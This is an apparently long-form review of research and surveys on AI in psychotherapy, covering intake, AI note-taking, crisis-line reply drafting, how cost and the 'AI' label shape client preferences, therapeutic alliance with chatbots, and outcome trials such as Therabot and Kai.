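An intake program asks new clients about their problem and its history, and passes the answers to a clinician before the first appointment. A triage program also sorts clients by urgency. The US clinicians were less positive about triage: 30% called it promising and 44% said it was not. A clinician can correct a faulty intake summary in the first session, but a client whom software wrongly ranks as low-risk may wait weeks before anyone notices the mistake.

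Diagnosis is also one of the few clinical tasks for which German psychotherapists saw some value in AI. The therapists in Wagner and Schwind's survey rated its usefulness for analysing patient information for diagnosis at 3.97 out of 6, the highest score for any use except virtual reality exercises. But they distinguished between AI advising on a diagnosis and AI making it, as did the specialists in the Darmstadt survey. Of those specialists, 25.4% strongly agreed with using AI as an additional expert in diagnosis, but only 3.7% strongly agreed with leaving the diagnosis to AI.

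There is little survey evidence on clients' views of AI intake. The closest figures come from the German public, 39.4% of whom strongly agreed with a specialist using AI for diagnosis and 17.3% with a diagnosis by AI alone. But diagnosis is only one purpose of intake, and many of these people may never have had therapy. One participant in the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder thought AI could save time by sorting patients into categories before the doctor came in. Heise online reports that clients of the therapy platform It's Complicated were particularly interested in tools that help them find the right therapist. These findings suggest some openness to AI before treatment begins. However, a thorough intake may ask about abuse and suicidal thoughts, and the findings don't show how many clients would be willing to tell software about either before meeting a person.

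### Notes

Note-taking software records the session, makes a transcript and drafts the clinical note, which the therapist then edits and signs. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, professionals in several countries accepted documentation more broadly than any other use of AI. Several said they could be more present with clients when they did not have to write. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, one clinician said that writing notes uses up the 30 minutes needed to recover after a hard session. But several professionals in the multi-country study had cut back on recording tools or given them up because of concerns about data protection.

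Talkspace, a US online therapy company, has published figures on how many of its therapists use its AI tool for writing session notes. The software removes identifying details from the session text, a language model drafts the note, and the therapist must make at least one edit before submitting it. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, by McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, who all work for Talkspace, reports that 94% of full-time therapists and 72% of contractors used the tool in an average week after the full launch. About 98% of therapists' ratings were positive, but they rated only 6.5% of the notes.

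On average, the notes that therapists submitted were 93% similar to the drafts. The drafts may have been very good, or the therapists may have checked them only lightly. Compliance with the editing rule doesn't show which, because one small change satisfies it. The study also provides little information about clients. Each client had to consent before the therapist could use the tool, but McCrudden and colleagues do not report how many refused.

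AI note-taking can save therapists a lot of time. In WUFT's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026), the therapist Kym Tolson says she now spends about two minutes per client on notes instead of 15 to 20, which would save five to eight hours a week with 25 clients. She also consults for Berries, the company that makes her tool, and warns that it sometimes invents things. At Talkspace, full-time therapists held 16.5 sessions a week after the tool arrived, up from 15.5 a year earlier, and their hours did not change significantly. A further analysis suggests that their caseloads may have been growing anyway.

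WUFT also reports on Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas who left her therapist over such a tool. She had asked for time to research it before agreeing. Halfway through a session, she noticed that her therapist was not taking notes as usual and had propped up an iPad, and she realised that it was recording her. She kept talking, but felt violated afterwards and cancelled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn found a new therapist and told them from the start that she did not want AI in her sessions.

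In this case the AI did not change what the therapist said, so the objection to AI-drafted replies cannot explain why Quinn left. An AI that records sessions also takes in what the client says. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist, told the same reporter that clients who know something else is listening may disclose less. One student in the study by Bates and colleagues fully favoured AI for scheduling but was cautious about note-taking because of privacy. Another said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around her sessions.

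*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reports more favourable evidence from focus groups with eight psychiatrists and four people who had played patients. Participants felt that having less to write allowed more authentic human connection. But the people playing patients had none of their own secrets recorded.

Asking for Quinn's consent and waiting for her answer would have prevented what happened to her. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told WUFT that a consent form alone is not enough, because people scroll past it or feel pressured to agree. She wants therapists to discuss any recording aloud with the client. Tolson says she does this and tells clients they can refuse.

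### Feedback to the therapist

Some programs assess the therapist's work in a session, for example by measuring empathy or listening skills. The therapist sees the result, and a supervisor or employer may want to see it too. Clinicians like this less than AI note-taking. Of the US clinicians, 18% called AI promising for training and supervision and 52% said it was not, although the counts for this question exceed the number of respondents by two. The German psychotherapists rated AI feedback on interpersonal factors at 2.35 out of 6, and only empathic support for patients scored lower.

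People who have tried such a tool can be much more positive. Wagner and Schwind cite a feedback system from Imel and colleagues that 90% of its users were willing to use in practice. Volunteers for a trial like this probably liked the idea already. Still, most of the German therapists were presumably rating something they had never seen, and they could easily have imagined software feedback as a daily inspection by an employer.

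Practice sessions are less controversial. In *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, some trainee therapists welcomed AI in training and administration, but students voiced concerns about its place in clinical care. The Swedish psychologists in *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* were likewise more open to practising on simulated patients than to letting an avatar stand in for them. Mistakes with a simulated patient harm nobody, and recordings of the sessions contain no confidential client information.

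There is even less evidence from clients about feedback software than about intake. Shaw and Bell tested only help with communication, the German survey had no question on feedback, and the students in Bates and colleagues' survey wrote mainly about administration, privacy, human connection and crises. Clients could reasonably favour or oppose feedback software. It needs the same recording as note-taking software and carries the same risk of a leak, but it evaluates the therapist, which a client who suspects that therapy is going badly might welcome. Researchers could test this by randomly splitting clients into two groups and describing a recording to each, telling one group that the therapist will use it only for notes and the other that it will also help the therapist improve.

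### Suggested replies

AI can advise a therapist on how to respond without writing the response. CAIA, a German tool for email counselling, displays panels beside the correspondence. The panels summarise the client's goals and circumstances, map the people in the client's life, propose hypotheses about what is going on and suggest a next step. Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026), in *CAIA in Practice*, gave the tool to 34 professional counsellors for four weeks and tracked which panels 31 of them opened.

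The counsellors opened the suggested next steps most often (190 of 1,128 openings), followed by the hypotheses (178). Both panels contain interpretations of the case, while the less popular ones mostly contain extracted facts. Counsellors also moved back and forth between the hypotheses and the summary of the client's circumstances more often than expected by chance, which suggests that they were checking the AI's guesses. This is some evidence that clinicians want AI for more than paperwork. However, opening a panel does not mean agreeing with it, and the clients were 13 trained students playing roles, so the counsellors did not risk losing a real client's trust.

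Counsellors at a crisis line in India talk to clients over WhatsApp, and since March 2025 they have been able to ask an AI "copilot" to draft a reply, which they can edit, send or discard. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 of the 69 counsellors who had used it for at least a month. Of these, 98% found it helpful, 89% were likely to continue using it, and 79% felt less stress. The survey excluded counsellors who had quickly dropped the copilot, so the figures probably overstate its popularity.

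Counsellors raised more doubts in interviews than in the survey. Of the 20 interviewed, some of whom did not use the copilot, 90% worried about authenticity, compared with about 11% of survey respondents. One interviewee said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences". Others feared that they would not develop the skills they would need when they moved on to phone calls. In the survey, 20% of respondents said the copilot helped most in suicide and self-harm cases, while 14% said it helped least in them.

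Pham and colleagues started with 94,209 messages and found that counsellors had substantially edited the AI's draft in 27,778 of them (29%). In the other 71%, counsellors either rejected the draft or sent it almost unchanged. Without separate figures for these two groups, we can't tell how often clients were reading the AI's words.

When counsellors edited a draft, they most often removed a question (55% of edited messages). They also removed expressions of empathy in 34% of edited messages and added them in 8%, even though empathy was the benefit they volunteered most often in the survey. The copilot's drafts may remind rushed counsellors to express empathy but include more of it than they think sounds natural.

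Pham and colleagues studied counsellors and did not ask clients what they thought of the copilot. In the survey, 16% of counsellors mentioned clients asking whether they were an AI, and in interviews some said they used the copilot less afterwards. Earlier research at the same crisis line found that clients suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations in which counsellors had no AI help. This share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of the clients who suspected AI, 21.5% said explicitly that they would prefer a human.

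A counsellor who writes every word can truthfully answer such a client with "no", but one who has just sent an AI draft has to explain that software wrote the message and a person chose it. If clients of the crisis line react as Shaw and Bell's participants did, they will trust the counsellor less after hearing that explanation, and less still if the counsellor hides the draft and they find out.

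## How cost, waiting and the AI label change what people choose

People who need therapy rarely choose between a human and an AI on equal terms. A human therapist may cost €120 a month and have no appointments until spring, while a chatbot may be free and answer at once. Researchers can study how price and delay affect the choice by describing each service in full, including its price and waiting time, and asking people to pick one. They can also test the effect of the "AI" label by applying it to something a human said.

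### What people give up for a human therapist

A choice experiment, also called choice-based conjoint analysis, asks people to choose among several invented services, each with a different mix of features. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to or takes away from a service's appeal. People have to give up some features to get others, whereas in an ordinary survey they can say that price, speed and a human therapist are all very important.

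In *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024) asked 2,108 German adults to choose one of three treatments, or none, in each of 20 sets. Either a psychotherapist or an AI provided the treatment, and the client got feedback within one hour or within three days. The treatment dealt with emotions in social situations, behaviour in social situations or relaxation techniques. Health insurance covered it in full, or the client paid €35 or €120 a month.

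Cost had a relative importance of 55%, the provider 31%, content 10% and waiting time 4%. These percentages depend on the options in the experiment, because relative importance is the gap between a feature's best and worst scores, divided by the sum of the gaps for all features. In an invented example, Anna's choices give a free service a score of +30 and one costing €120 a score of −30. A human therapist scores +15 and an AI −15, while feedback within an hour scores +5 and within three days −5. The gaps are 60 for cost, 30 for provider and 10 for waiting, which add up to 100, so cost counts for 60%, provider for 30% and waiting for 10%.

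If the longer wait were four months instead of three days, and this widened Anna's gap for waiting to 60, the gaps would add up to 150. Cost would then fall to 40%, provider to 20%, and waiting would rise to 40%, even though Anna cares about cost and human therapists as much as before.

The German percentages are just as sensitive. Among women, the average score was +99.6 for full insurance cover, +7.6 for €35 a month and −107 for €120. The gap for cost is therefore about 207 points, compared with 122 for the provider. Without the €120 option, and with nothing else changed, the gap for cost would have been only 92 points, and the provider would have been the most important attribute, at about 52% against 39% for cost. So the finding that cost matters most means that the difference between paying nothing and paying €120 matters more to these Germans than the difference between a therapist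 and an AI. Germany's statutory insurance covers psychotherapy for patients who clinically need it, which probably makes paying for it especially unattractive.

The 4% for waiting time has little bearing on waiting lists, because Jagemann and colleagues only compared waiting an hour for feedback with waiting three days. They conclude that participants did not seem interested in AI's instant availability, but they also cite an average wait in Germany of 142 days between a first consultation and the start of therapy. Lenz, König and Hajek (2026) ran a choice experiment with German adults who had been in therapy. Waiting time ranked third of five attributes, behind the setting (such as individual therapy) and the therapist's experience but ahead of whether sessions were face to face. None of their options was an AI, so neither experiment shows how many people would choose an AI now over a therapist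 in five months.

### How the AI option fared

With everything else equal, 171 of the 2,108 participants (8.1%) preferred the AI to the psychotherapist. Men were somewhat more likely than women to prefer it (9.8% against 6.7%). People who had used a mental health app were much more likely to prefer it than those who had not (17.5% against 7.2%), while people who had been in therapy were less likely to prefer it than those who had not (6.5% against 9.2%). Age made no difference.

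The share who would choose an AI in practice would differ from 8.1%, because the services would seldom cost the same. Adding the average scores for provider and cost gives a rough ranking of the six combinations. Higher scores in the table mean a more attractive service.

| Service | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapist, covered by insurance | 160 | 158 |
| Psychotherapist, €35 a month | 68 | 59 |
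| AI, covered by insurance | 39 | 50 |
| Psychotherapist, €120 a month | −46 | −55 |
| AI, €35 a month | −53 | −49 |
| AI, €120 a month | −168 | −163 |

On average, women clearly prefer a therapist at €35 a month to a free AI, while men prefer the therapist only slightly. Both much prefer the free AI to a therapist at €120. If a therapist's appeal falls steadily between the two prices, the average woman would switch to the free AI once the therapist cost about €57 a month, and the average man at about €42. Individuals vary, and some would never switch, but many of the 92% who prefer a human would take the AI if the human cost enough.

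Jagemann and colleagues did not tell participants how well either treatment works, so some may have rejected the AI because they assumed it was less effective. *Preferences for e-Mental Health Interventions in Germany*, an earlier choice experiment with 1,984 people, did include proven effectiveness, and participants valued it highly, along with a low price and personal contact with a psychotherapist. In *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap*, people were less willing to try or pay for AI counselling than counselling from a human expert, partly because they expected it to work less well. Good trial results might raise the 8.1%. That figure may also be out of date, since Jagemann and colleagues collected their data in 2023, when only 7% of participants had ever used a mental health app.

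### The same words with a different label

Expectations about AI affect people's judgements even when no AI is involved. In *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, Blake, Berman and Solomon had 300 people listen to two recordings with identical content, both from a human therapist, and told them that one of the therapists was AI-generated. Listeners rated that therapist lower on empathy and the credibility of the treatment, and they expected the treatment to be less successful.

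Each listener heard both versions, so the label was the obvious difference between them, and some listeners may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The label might matter less to a client who only ever meets an AI and can't make that comparison. The effect may also depend on the problem, since the AI label mattered less for factual questions in Zhang and Lian's experiment.

*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate excerpts from three human therapy sessions and three that a customised version of ChatGPT had written. Without labels, the students rated the AI's excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. When the researchers swapped the labels, the students again preferred the AI's excerpts, now believing that a human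 had written them. When they learned the true sources, they preferred the human excerpts. Both times they saw labels, then, the students preferred the excerpts labelled as human. However, they all went through the stages in the same order, and by the last one they knew that the researchers had misled them, which may have affected their ratings.

People who judge AI answers without labels often like them. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists answer mental health questions. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists to rate three pairs each, without mentioning that AI had written some of the answers. The adults rated the AI answers higher for clarity, supportiveness, respect and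 how well they answered the question, and liked them more overall. The therapists agreed, and also rated the AI answers as more professionally acceptable, though the evidence from such a small group is weaker.

When Wang and colleagues asked the adults whom they would rather turn to with a mental health question, 76% preferred a human therapist. About 16% had no preference, 9% moderately preferred a language model, and nobody strongly preferred one. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend language models to patients for general information. For the kind of advice given in therapy sessions, 4% were somewhat likely to recommend them and 70% were extremely unlikely to.

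These results are compatible because a good answer is only part of what people want from a therapist. A reader can find a chatbot's answer kinder than a therapist's and still want someone who will remember them next month and can act in an emergency. The forum also put the therapists at a disadvantage, because they were writing to strangers and couldn't ask questions before offering advice, as they might have in a session. The ChatGPT answers were also much longer. A randomly chosen one was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and readers may have taken the extra length as a sign of care.

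When Wang and colleagues asked the raters after the rating who had written each answer, they identified both answers in a pair correctly about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. Ratings did not differ significantly between those who could tell who wrote the answers and those who could not. This may be because the raters had no reason to think about authorship until they had finished rating.

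Results are similar for whole conversations. According to Florida Tech, researchers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gave 63 therapists transcripts of sessions with either a human therapist or Pi, an AI chatbot. The therapists could not tell which was which and, on average, rated the AI's sessions higher. This weakens the suspicion that clinicians can see faults in an AI's conversation that others miss. But the therapists rated overall quality, and a pleasant conversation that overlooks a sign of suicide risk could score well. Therapists would need to check specifically for missed warnings before anyone could dismiss clinicians' worries about safety.

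If hiding the label were morally acceptable, a service could do so to keep the higher ratings, but clients might find out. Shaw and Bell's participants gave their lowest ratings to hidden AI help. Although blind ratings measure the quality of the text well, they are therefore a poor predictor of how clients will receive it.

### Choosing an AI or being assigned one

Most studies either assign participants a source of support or give them the one they asked for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated participants' preferences from the source they were assigned. In two experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five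 minutes to talk by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The AI and the human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive.

The analysis covered 944 people, of whom 616 (65%) had chosen the AI. Among those who had chosen the AI, people who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people who got a human stranger. Among those who had chosen a human, people who got the AI were still 0.52 points more satisfied, so the title slightly overstates the result. The AI had no significant lead in this group on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. People who got the AI they had chosen were about 0.78 points more satisfied than people who got it against their wishes. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

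Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but could not randomise what people wanted. Those who chose the AI already expected less judgement and better advice from it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether choosing makes AI support better or whether people who like AI enjoy it more. A researcher could test this by letting a random half of participants choose their partner, assigning partners to the other half, and comparing the people in each half who wanted and got the AI.

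Under either explanation, if a clinic tests an agent on volunteers, finds that they like it, and then gives it to everyone on the waiting list, satisfaction will probably be lower among the rest, because the volunteers wanted an AI. Treatment may also suffer. Jagemann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 52 studies, with about 16,000 patients, in which accommodating patients' preferences was associated with lower dropout and better results from psychotherapy. A clinic should therefore ask clients what they want before assigning them, and separately track those who wanted a human.

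The experiment cannot show how the AI compares with a therapist because the human listeners were untrained participants, who wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote about 57. People who would choose an AI over a stranger may still choose a therapist over both.

Clients would report different preferences if asked after a conversation. Among people who talked to a human, the share who would choose an AI over a human stranger fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% after it. Among those who talked to an AI, the share rose only from about 68% to 70.1%. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI draws people towards it, but most of the gap between the groups comes from people who became more open to talking to a human after doing so. They had also found their listener much less judgemental than they expected. If a clinic gives every new client an AI first, clients who fear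 being judged never have the experience that might change their minds.

The shift towards AI was clearer over a longer period. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose a chatbot to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both, and "human" could mean a friend or a therapist. Among those told to discuss personal topics, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, but it barely changed among those told to discuss other things. The researchers asked about preferences and did not check whom people actually turned to.

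*A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports a similar effect on willingness to see a clinician. In two experiments with 1,175 people, participants described a personal problem to GPT-4 Turbo, which acted either as a therapist or as a neutral interviewer. Those who talked to the AI therapist felt better about their problem and were more willing to use AI for therapy in future, but less willing to seek therapy from a human. So if a clinic offers clients an AI agent while they wait, some could give up their place in the queue as a result. The clinic might record that as a free choice, although its agent had influenced it.

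### Who uses chatbots, and why

The best recent data on use in the United States come from a KFF (2026) poll of 1,343 adults, most of them recruited by random sampling. In the past year, 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health. Much of this use did not resemble therapy. About 11% of all adults had looked up symptoms or conditions, and the same share had asked for advice or coping skills. Only 9% had talked through their own concerns with the AI as they might with a companion, and 7% had used it to help decide whether to seek professional care.

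Uninsured adults use chatbots more than insured adults do (30% against 14%), which suggests that lack of care leads people to use them. But uninsured people are also younger on average, and younger people use AI more.

KFF also asked users for their reasons. The most common major reason was wanting quick information or support (65%). Looking something up before deciding whether to see a provider was a major reason for 41%, and feeling more comfortable doing so privately was one for 36%. Fewer users gave reasons directly related to a lack of access to care. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and for 18%, it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. At least 63% of users therefore gave neither of these as a major reason.

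However, 38% of users under 30 cited lack of a provider or appointment, and 29% cited cost. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. All these figures cover people who used AI for any kind of health advice, and far more of them asked about physical than mental health. Therapy is often harder to find and afford than a visit to a doctor, so the shares citing access or cost might be higher among people who used AI for their mental health.

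"Quick" is also an ambiguous reason. Someone who gives it may want a fact in seconds, or may prefer a therapist but face a long wait. Neuroscience News suggested that long waits explain why many UK respondents in the 35-country survey would use AI for counselling. But the UK share was well below the average for all the countries, so long waits cannot be the whole explanation.

Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, surveyed 1,155 US students and 651 adults from the general population. Both groups saw AI as more affordable and accessible, and therapists as better at almost everything else, including emotional support. People who thought AI was affordable were no more likely to plan to use it. But people who thought therapy was affordable were considerably more likely to plan to see a therapist, and this was the strongest predictor in both groups. Perhaps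 nearly everyone assumes chatbots are cheap, so this belief no longer separates users from non-users. If these links are causal, making therapy cheaper would change people's plans more than making AI even cheaper.

Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, studied users of Ash, the AI model adapted for therapy. Of the 258 who had been in therapy and compared it with Ash, 67% said Ash was more helpful. People who had avoided therapy out of shame or stigma rated Ash 0.75 points higher against their past therapy on a five-point scale, and people who had trouble getting access rated it 0.51 points higher. Those held back by cost did not rate it significantly higher, although cost and access problems were the best predictors of how intensively people used the app. Someone who cannot afford therapy may therefore use Ash heavily without thinking it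 is better. As with other surveys of current users, this one probably missed people who disliked the app and stopped using it.

### Choosing AI and settling for it

A woman without insurance who talks to a chatbot every evening and finds it helpful is a satisfied user, but it is reasonable to argue either way about whether she has accepted it as a therapist.

One answer is that a woman who uses a chatbot because she cannot afford a therapist has still chosen it, just as someone who rents a small flat because they cannot afford a house has chosen the flat. She could have read a self-help book, called a friend or done nothing, and she decided that the chatbot was better. Discounting her choice because she is poor would ignore the judgement of the person who knows her situation best. In KFF's poll, 85% of people who had used AI for their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the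 quality of its answers, though only 27% were very satisfied. Some people might prefer the chatbot even if therapy were free, for example because they are ashamed to tell another human about their drinking.

The other answer is that her use shows only that she prefers a chatbot to the other options available to her. She has never been able to choose between an AI and a therapist. The German experiment suggests that if both were free she would probably pick the human, as about nine in ten participants did. On this view, high use among uninsured people is evidence of how many people lack care. An insurer that treats it as evidence of a preference for AI has a reason not to pay for therapists.

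The second answer is more convincing about replacement. The first is right that her choice deserves respect, and it supports letting her keep the chatbot. But her choosing a chatbot over nothing doesn't show whether she would choose it over a therapist. When YouGov offered an in-person visit as the alternative, only 23% of respondents were comfortable with an AI.

Many people may want both AI and a professional. In *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, 82 Australian adults said which kind of support they would ideally use in future. About 52% wanted both, 27% only professionals and 20% only AI. Although the question was about ideal use, their comments suggest that some still had real prices in mind, since they praised AI for being free and described the cost of professionals as a barrier.

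A health service could test whether people on its waiting list choose a chatbot over a therapist or settle for one because they cannot yet see a therapist. It could offer a random half of those already using a chatbot a free appointment with a therapist within a week, while the rest wait as usual. People who decline the appointment and keep using the chatbot have chosen it over a therapist. Those who accept and stop using the chatbot had been settling for it, and those who keep both were using the chatbot for something that a weekly session does not provide. The service should also ask people why they declined, because someone who feels better needs nothing more, while someone who is afraid of being judged may need a gentler introduction to a therapist.

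## Clinical reasons to keep a human therapist, and the evidence against them

Someone who would rather see a human therapist might recover just as well with an AI, and someone who enjoys talking to an AI might get worse. Preferences therefore can't settle whether replacing therapists would harm clients. Clinicians who think it would usually rely on three claims:

- Therapy works partly through the bond between client and therapist.
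- An AI cannot form that bond, or cannot use it to help the client.
- Clients in crisis need judgement that AI lacks.

Together these claims suggest, but don't prove, that replacing human therapists would leave clients worse off. If the bond accounts for only a small part of the benefit, an AI could make up for a weaker bond by being available every night instead of for an hour a week. An AI could also give bad advice that harms clients who have bonded with it. So trials that record how clients fare matter even to someone who accepts all three claims.

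### How much the bond matters

Clients who report a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to improve more. In 2018 Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 clients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome, which means that alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The link is modest but consistent across types of therapy. It does not prove that the alliance causes the improvement, since clients whose symptoms have eased will probably think better of their therapists.

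To find out whether a stronger alliance comes before or after symptom relief, researchers measure both repeatedly during treatment. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reviews this research, which shows that when a patient's alliance rises, symptoms tend to be lower at the next session, and that symptom relief also strengthens the alliance. In the paper's own trial in Sweden, participants with a stronger alliance had fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment, while symptoms did not predict later alliance. The effect was tiny, with a difference of one standard deviation in alliance corresponding to 0.07 standard deviations in later symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

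Some participants in the same trial worked through the nine-week programme without feedback from anyone. On a social anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 68, they averaged 24.4 at the end, compared with 26.2 for participants who got feedback and 40.0 for those on the waiting list. They improved a great deal without anyone to bond with. But social anxiety responds well to exercises that a self-help book can describe, such as starting a conversation with a stranger. The bond may matter more to a widow whose treatment is almost entirely talking about her husband.

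### Whether clients bond with software

Chatbot users do report a therapeutic alliance, often a strong one. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, gave a short version of the Working Alliance Inventory to 1,205 users of the Wysa app who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, users gave it an average of 3.64 out of 5 overall and 3.98 for the bond. The average was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered again, and those who disliked the app were probably the least likely to do so. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, compared Woebot users' scores with published scores for face-to-face and group CBT, and concluded that users' bonds with Woebot were comparable to clients'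 bonds with human therapists. All five researchers worked for Woebot's company, and the users had chosen an app, so they may have differed from the clients in the other studies.

Both apps relied largely on prepared replies, but people also report a bond with systems that write their own. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial of two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety, users formed an alliance early and it stayed stable over four weeks. This was true for both CBT and psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the conflicts behind a person's symptoms.

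These scores may not measure the same thing as clients' scores for therapists. The inventory asks about agreement on goals and tasks, which can work much the same way with software. It also asks whether the therapist likes and respects the client, and cares about them even when they do something the therapist disapproves of. Clients can be right or wrong about a therapist's feelings toward them, and may find out when they lose their temper or miss three appointments. When they agree with the same statements about an app, they are describing how the conversations feel to them.

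Whether this difference matters depends on how the bond helps. If clients improve because they feel understood, it might not matter what produces that feeling. But if they need someone who remembers what they said in March and judges when to contradict them, a chatbot and a therapist could get the same alliance score while providing very different treatment. Therapists also rely on the alliance when they tell clients things they don't want to hear. A client who trusts his therapist will tolerate being told that he is avoiding his brother, and a chatbot that never says such things makes no use of that trust.

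Researchers can test this by checking whether alliance with an AI predicts recovery. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that Israeli students who reported a stronger alliance with Kai, an AI agent in a messaging app, improved considerably more. However, students who felt better for other reasons may have rated Kai more warmly.

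The Swedish trial tested the bond by giving participants weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI or a human therapist. The researchers told half of each group the truth about the source and told the other half the opposite. Neither the real source nor the stated one made a detectable difference to the alliance. Some participants who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026). Some of them may have felt understood partly because they thought a person was writing. But most participants were unsure of the source, and when the researchers offered to reveal it afterwards, only about one in five wanted to know.

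People can form a bond with an AI, at least as questionnaires measure bonds. It is still plausible that an AI cannot use that bond as well as a therapist can, and we can test that only by looking at treatment outcomes.

### Trials against a waiting list

The best-known outcome trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College developed. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot's users received daily prompts for four weeks and could then keep using it as they liked for another four.

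After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among people using Therabot, compared with 2.6 among those on the waiting list. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points compared with 0.1, and scores for concerns about weight and eating fell by 9.8 compared with 1.7. Effect sizes ranged from about 0.63 to 0.90 across the three conditions and two time points, which researchers usually consider medium to large. People used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients typically rate theirs with a therapist.

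This is good evidence that Therabot helps more than waiting does. The trial cannot show whether Therabot helps as much as a therapist, because nobody in it saw one. It also cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapeutic content from the effect of having something attentive to write to every day. Staff read the messages and stepped in where necessary, so the 106 users were not relying on AI alone. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that no generative AI is ready to operate in mental health care without human oversight.

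Other chatbots have done less well. *Anna vs. Judith* randomly assigned 102 adults to one of its two AI treatments or a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 0.79 standard deviations with the psychodynamic AI and 0.72 with the CBT one, but they also fell by 0.54 on the waiting list. Without that comparison, the software would have appeared to cause improvement that mostly happened anyway. Neither AI was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment. A month later, the psychodynamic AI was significantly better and the CBT one was not. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reported a null result for a chatbot for women during pregnancy and after birth.

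The chatbot's therapy-specific design may also matter less than its developers hope. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment. Both chatbots reduced depression, but the trial was a pilot, too small to rank them.

### Trials against human therapists

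In the largest recent comparison with human-led treatment, Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned distressed students to 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weekly group sessions with a licensed clinical psychologist, or a waiting list. Their two papers on the trial report 995 and 977 participants. The table shows average scores from the second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). Higher scores are worse, except for well-being.

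| Measure | Kai, before → after | Group therapy, before → after | Waiting list, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
| Depression (0–27) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |
| Trauma symptoms | 4.25 → 3.51 | 4.39 → 3.81 | 4.57 → 4.04 |
| Well-being (0–100) | 54.86 → 61.40 | 52.39 → 53.10 | 52.95 → 50.39 |

Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety by about 2.1 points, an effect size of roughly 0.43. But Kai's users improved by only 0.9 points. The other 1.2 points came from group members getting worse, by almost exactly as much as students on the waiting list. Twelve sessions with a psychologist had no visible effect on anxiety, so group therapy was a weak comparison in this trial. The study took place during prolonged security tensions in Israel, which may explain why anxiety rose among students without Kai. The difference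 in depression between Kai and group therapy was not significant after Shoshani and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, and trauma symptoms did not differ between any of the groups.

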